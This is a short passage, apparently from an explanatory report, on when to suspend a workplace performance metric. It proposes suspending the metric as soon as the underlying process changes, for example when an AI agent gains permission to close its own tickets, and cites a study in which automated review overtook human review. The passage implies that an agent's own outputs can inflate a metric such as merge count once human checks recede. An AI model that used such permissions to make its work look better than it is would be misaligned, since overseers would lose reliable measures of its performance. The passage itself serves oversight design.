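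Even so, the rule is slow because each month's outcomes take two months to arrive. The shop should therefore also suspend the metric as soon as the process behind it changes, such as when the agent gains permission to close its own tickets. At the company that He and colleagues studied, this second rule would have flagged the merge count in 2025, when automated review overtook human review. A rule triggered by a rise in reversals would still not have flagged it by April 2026.
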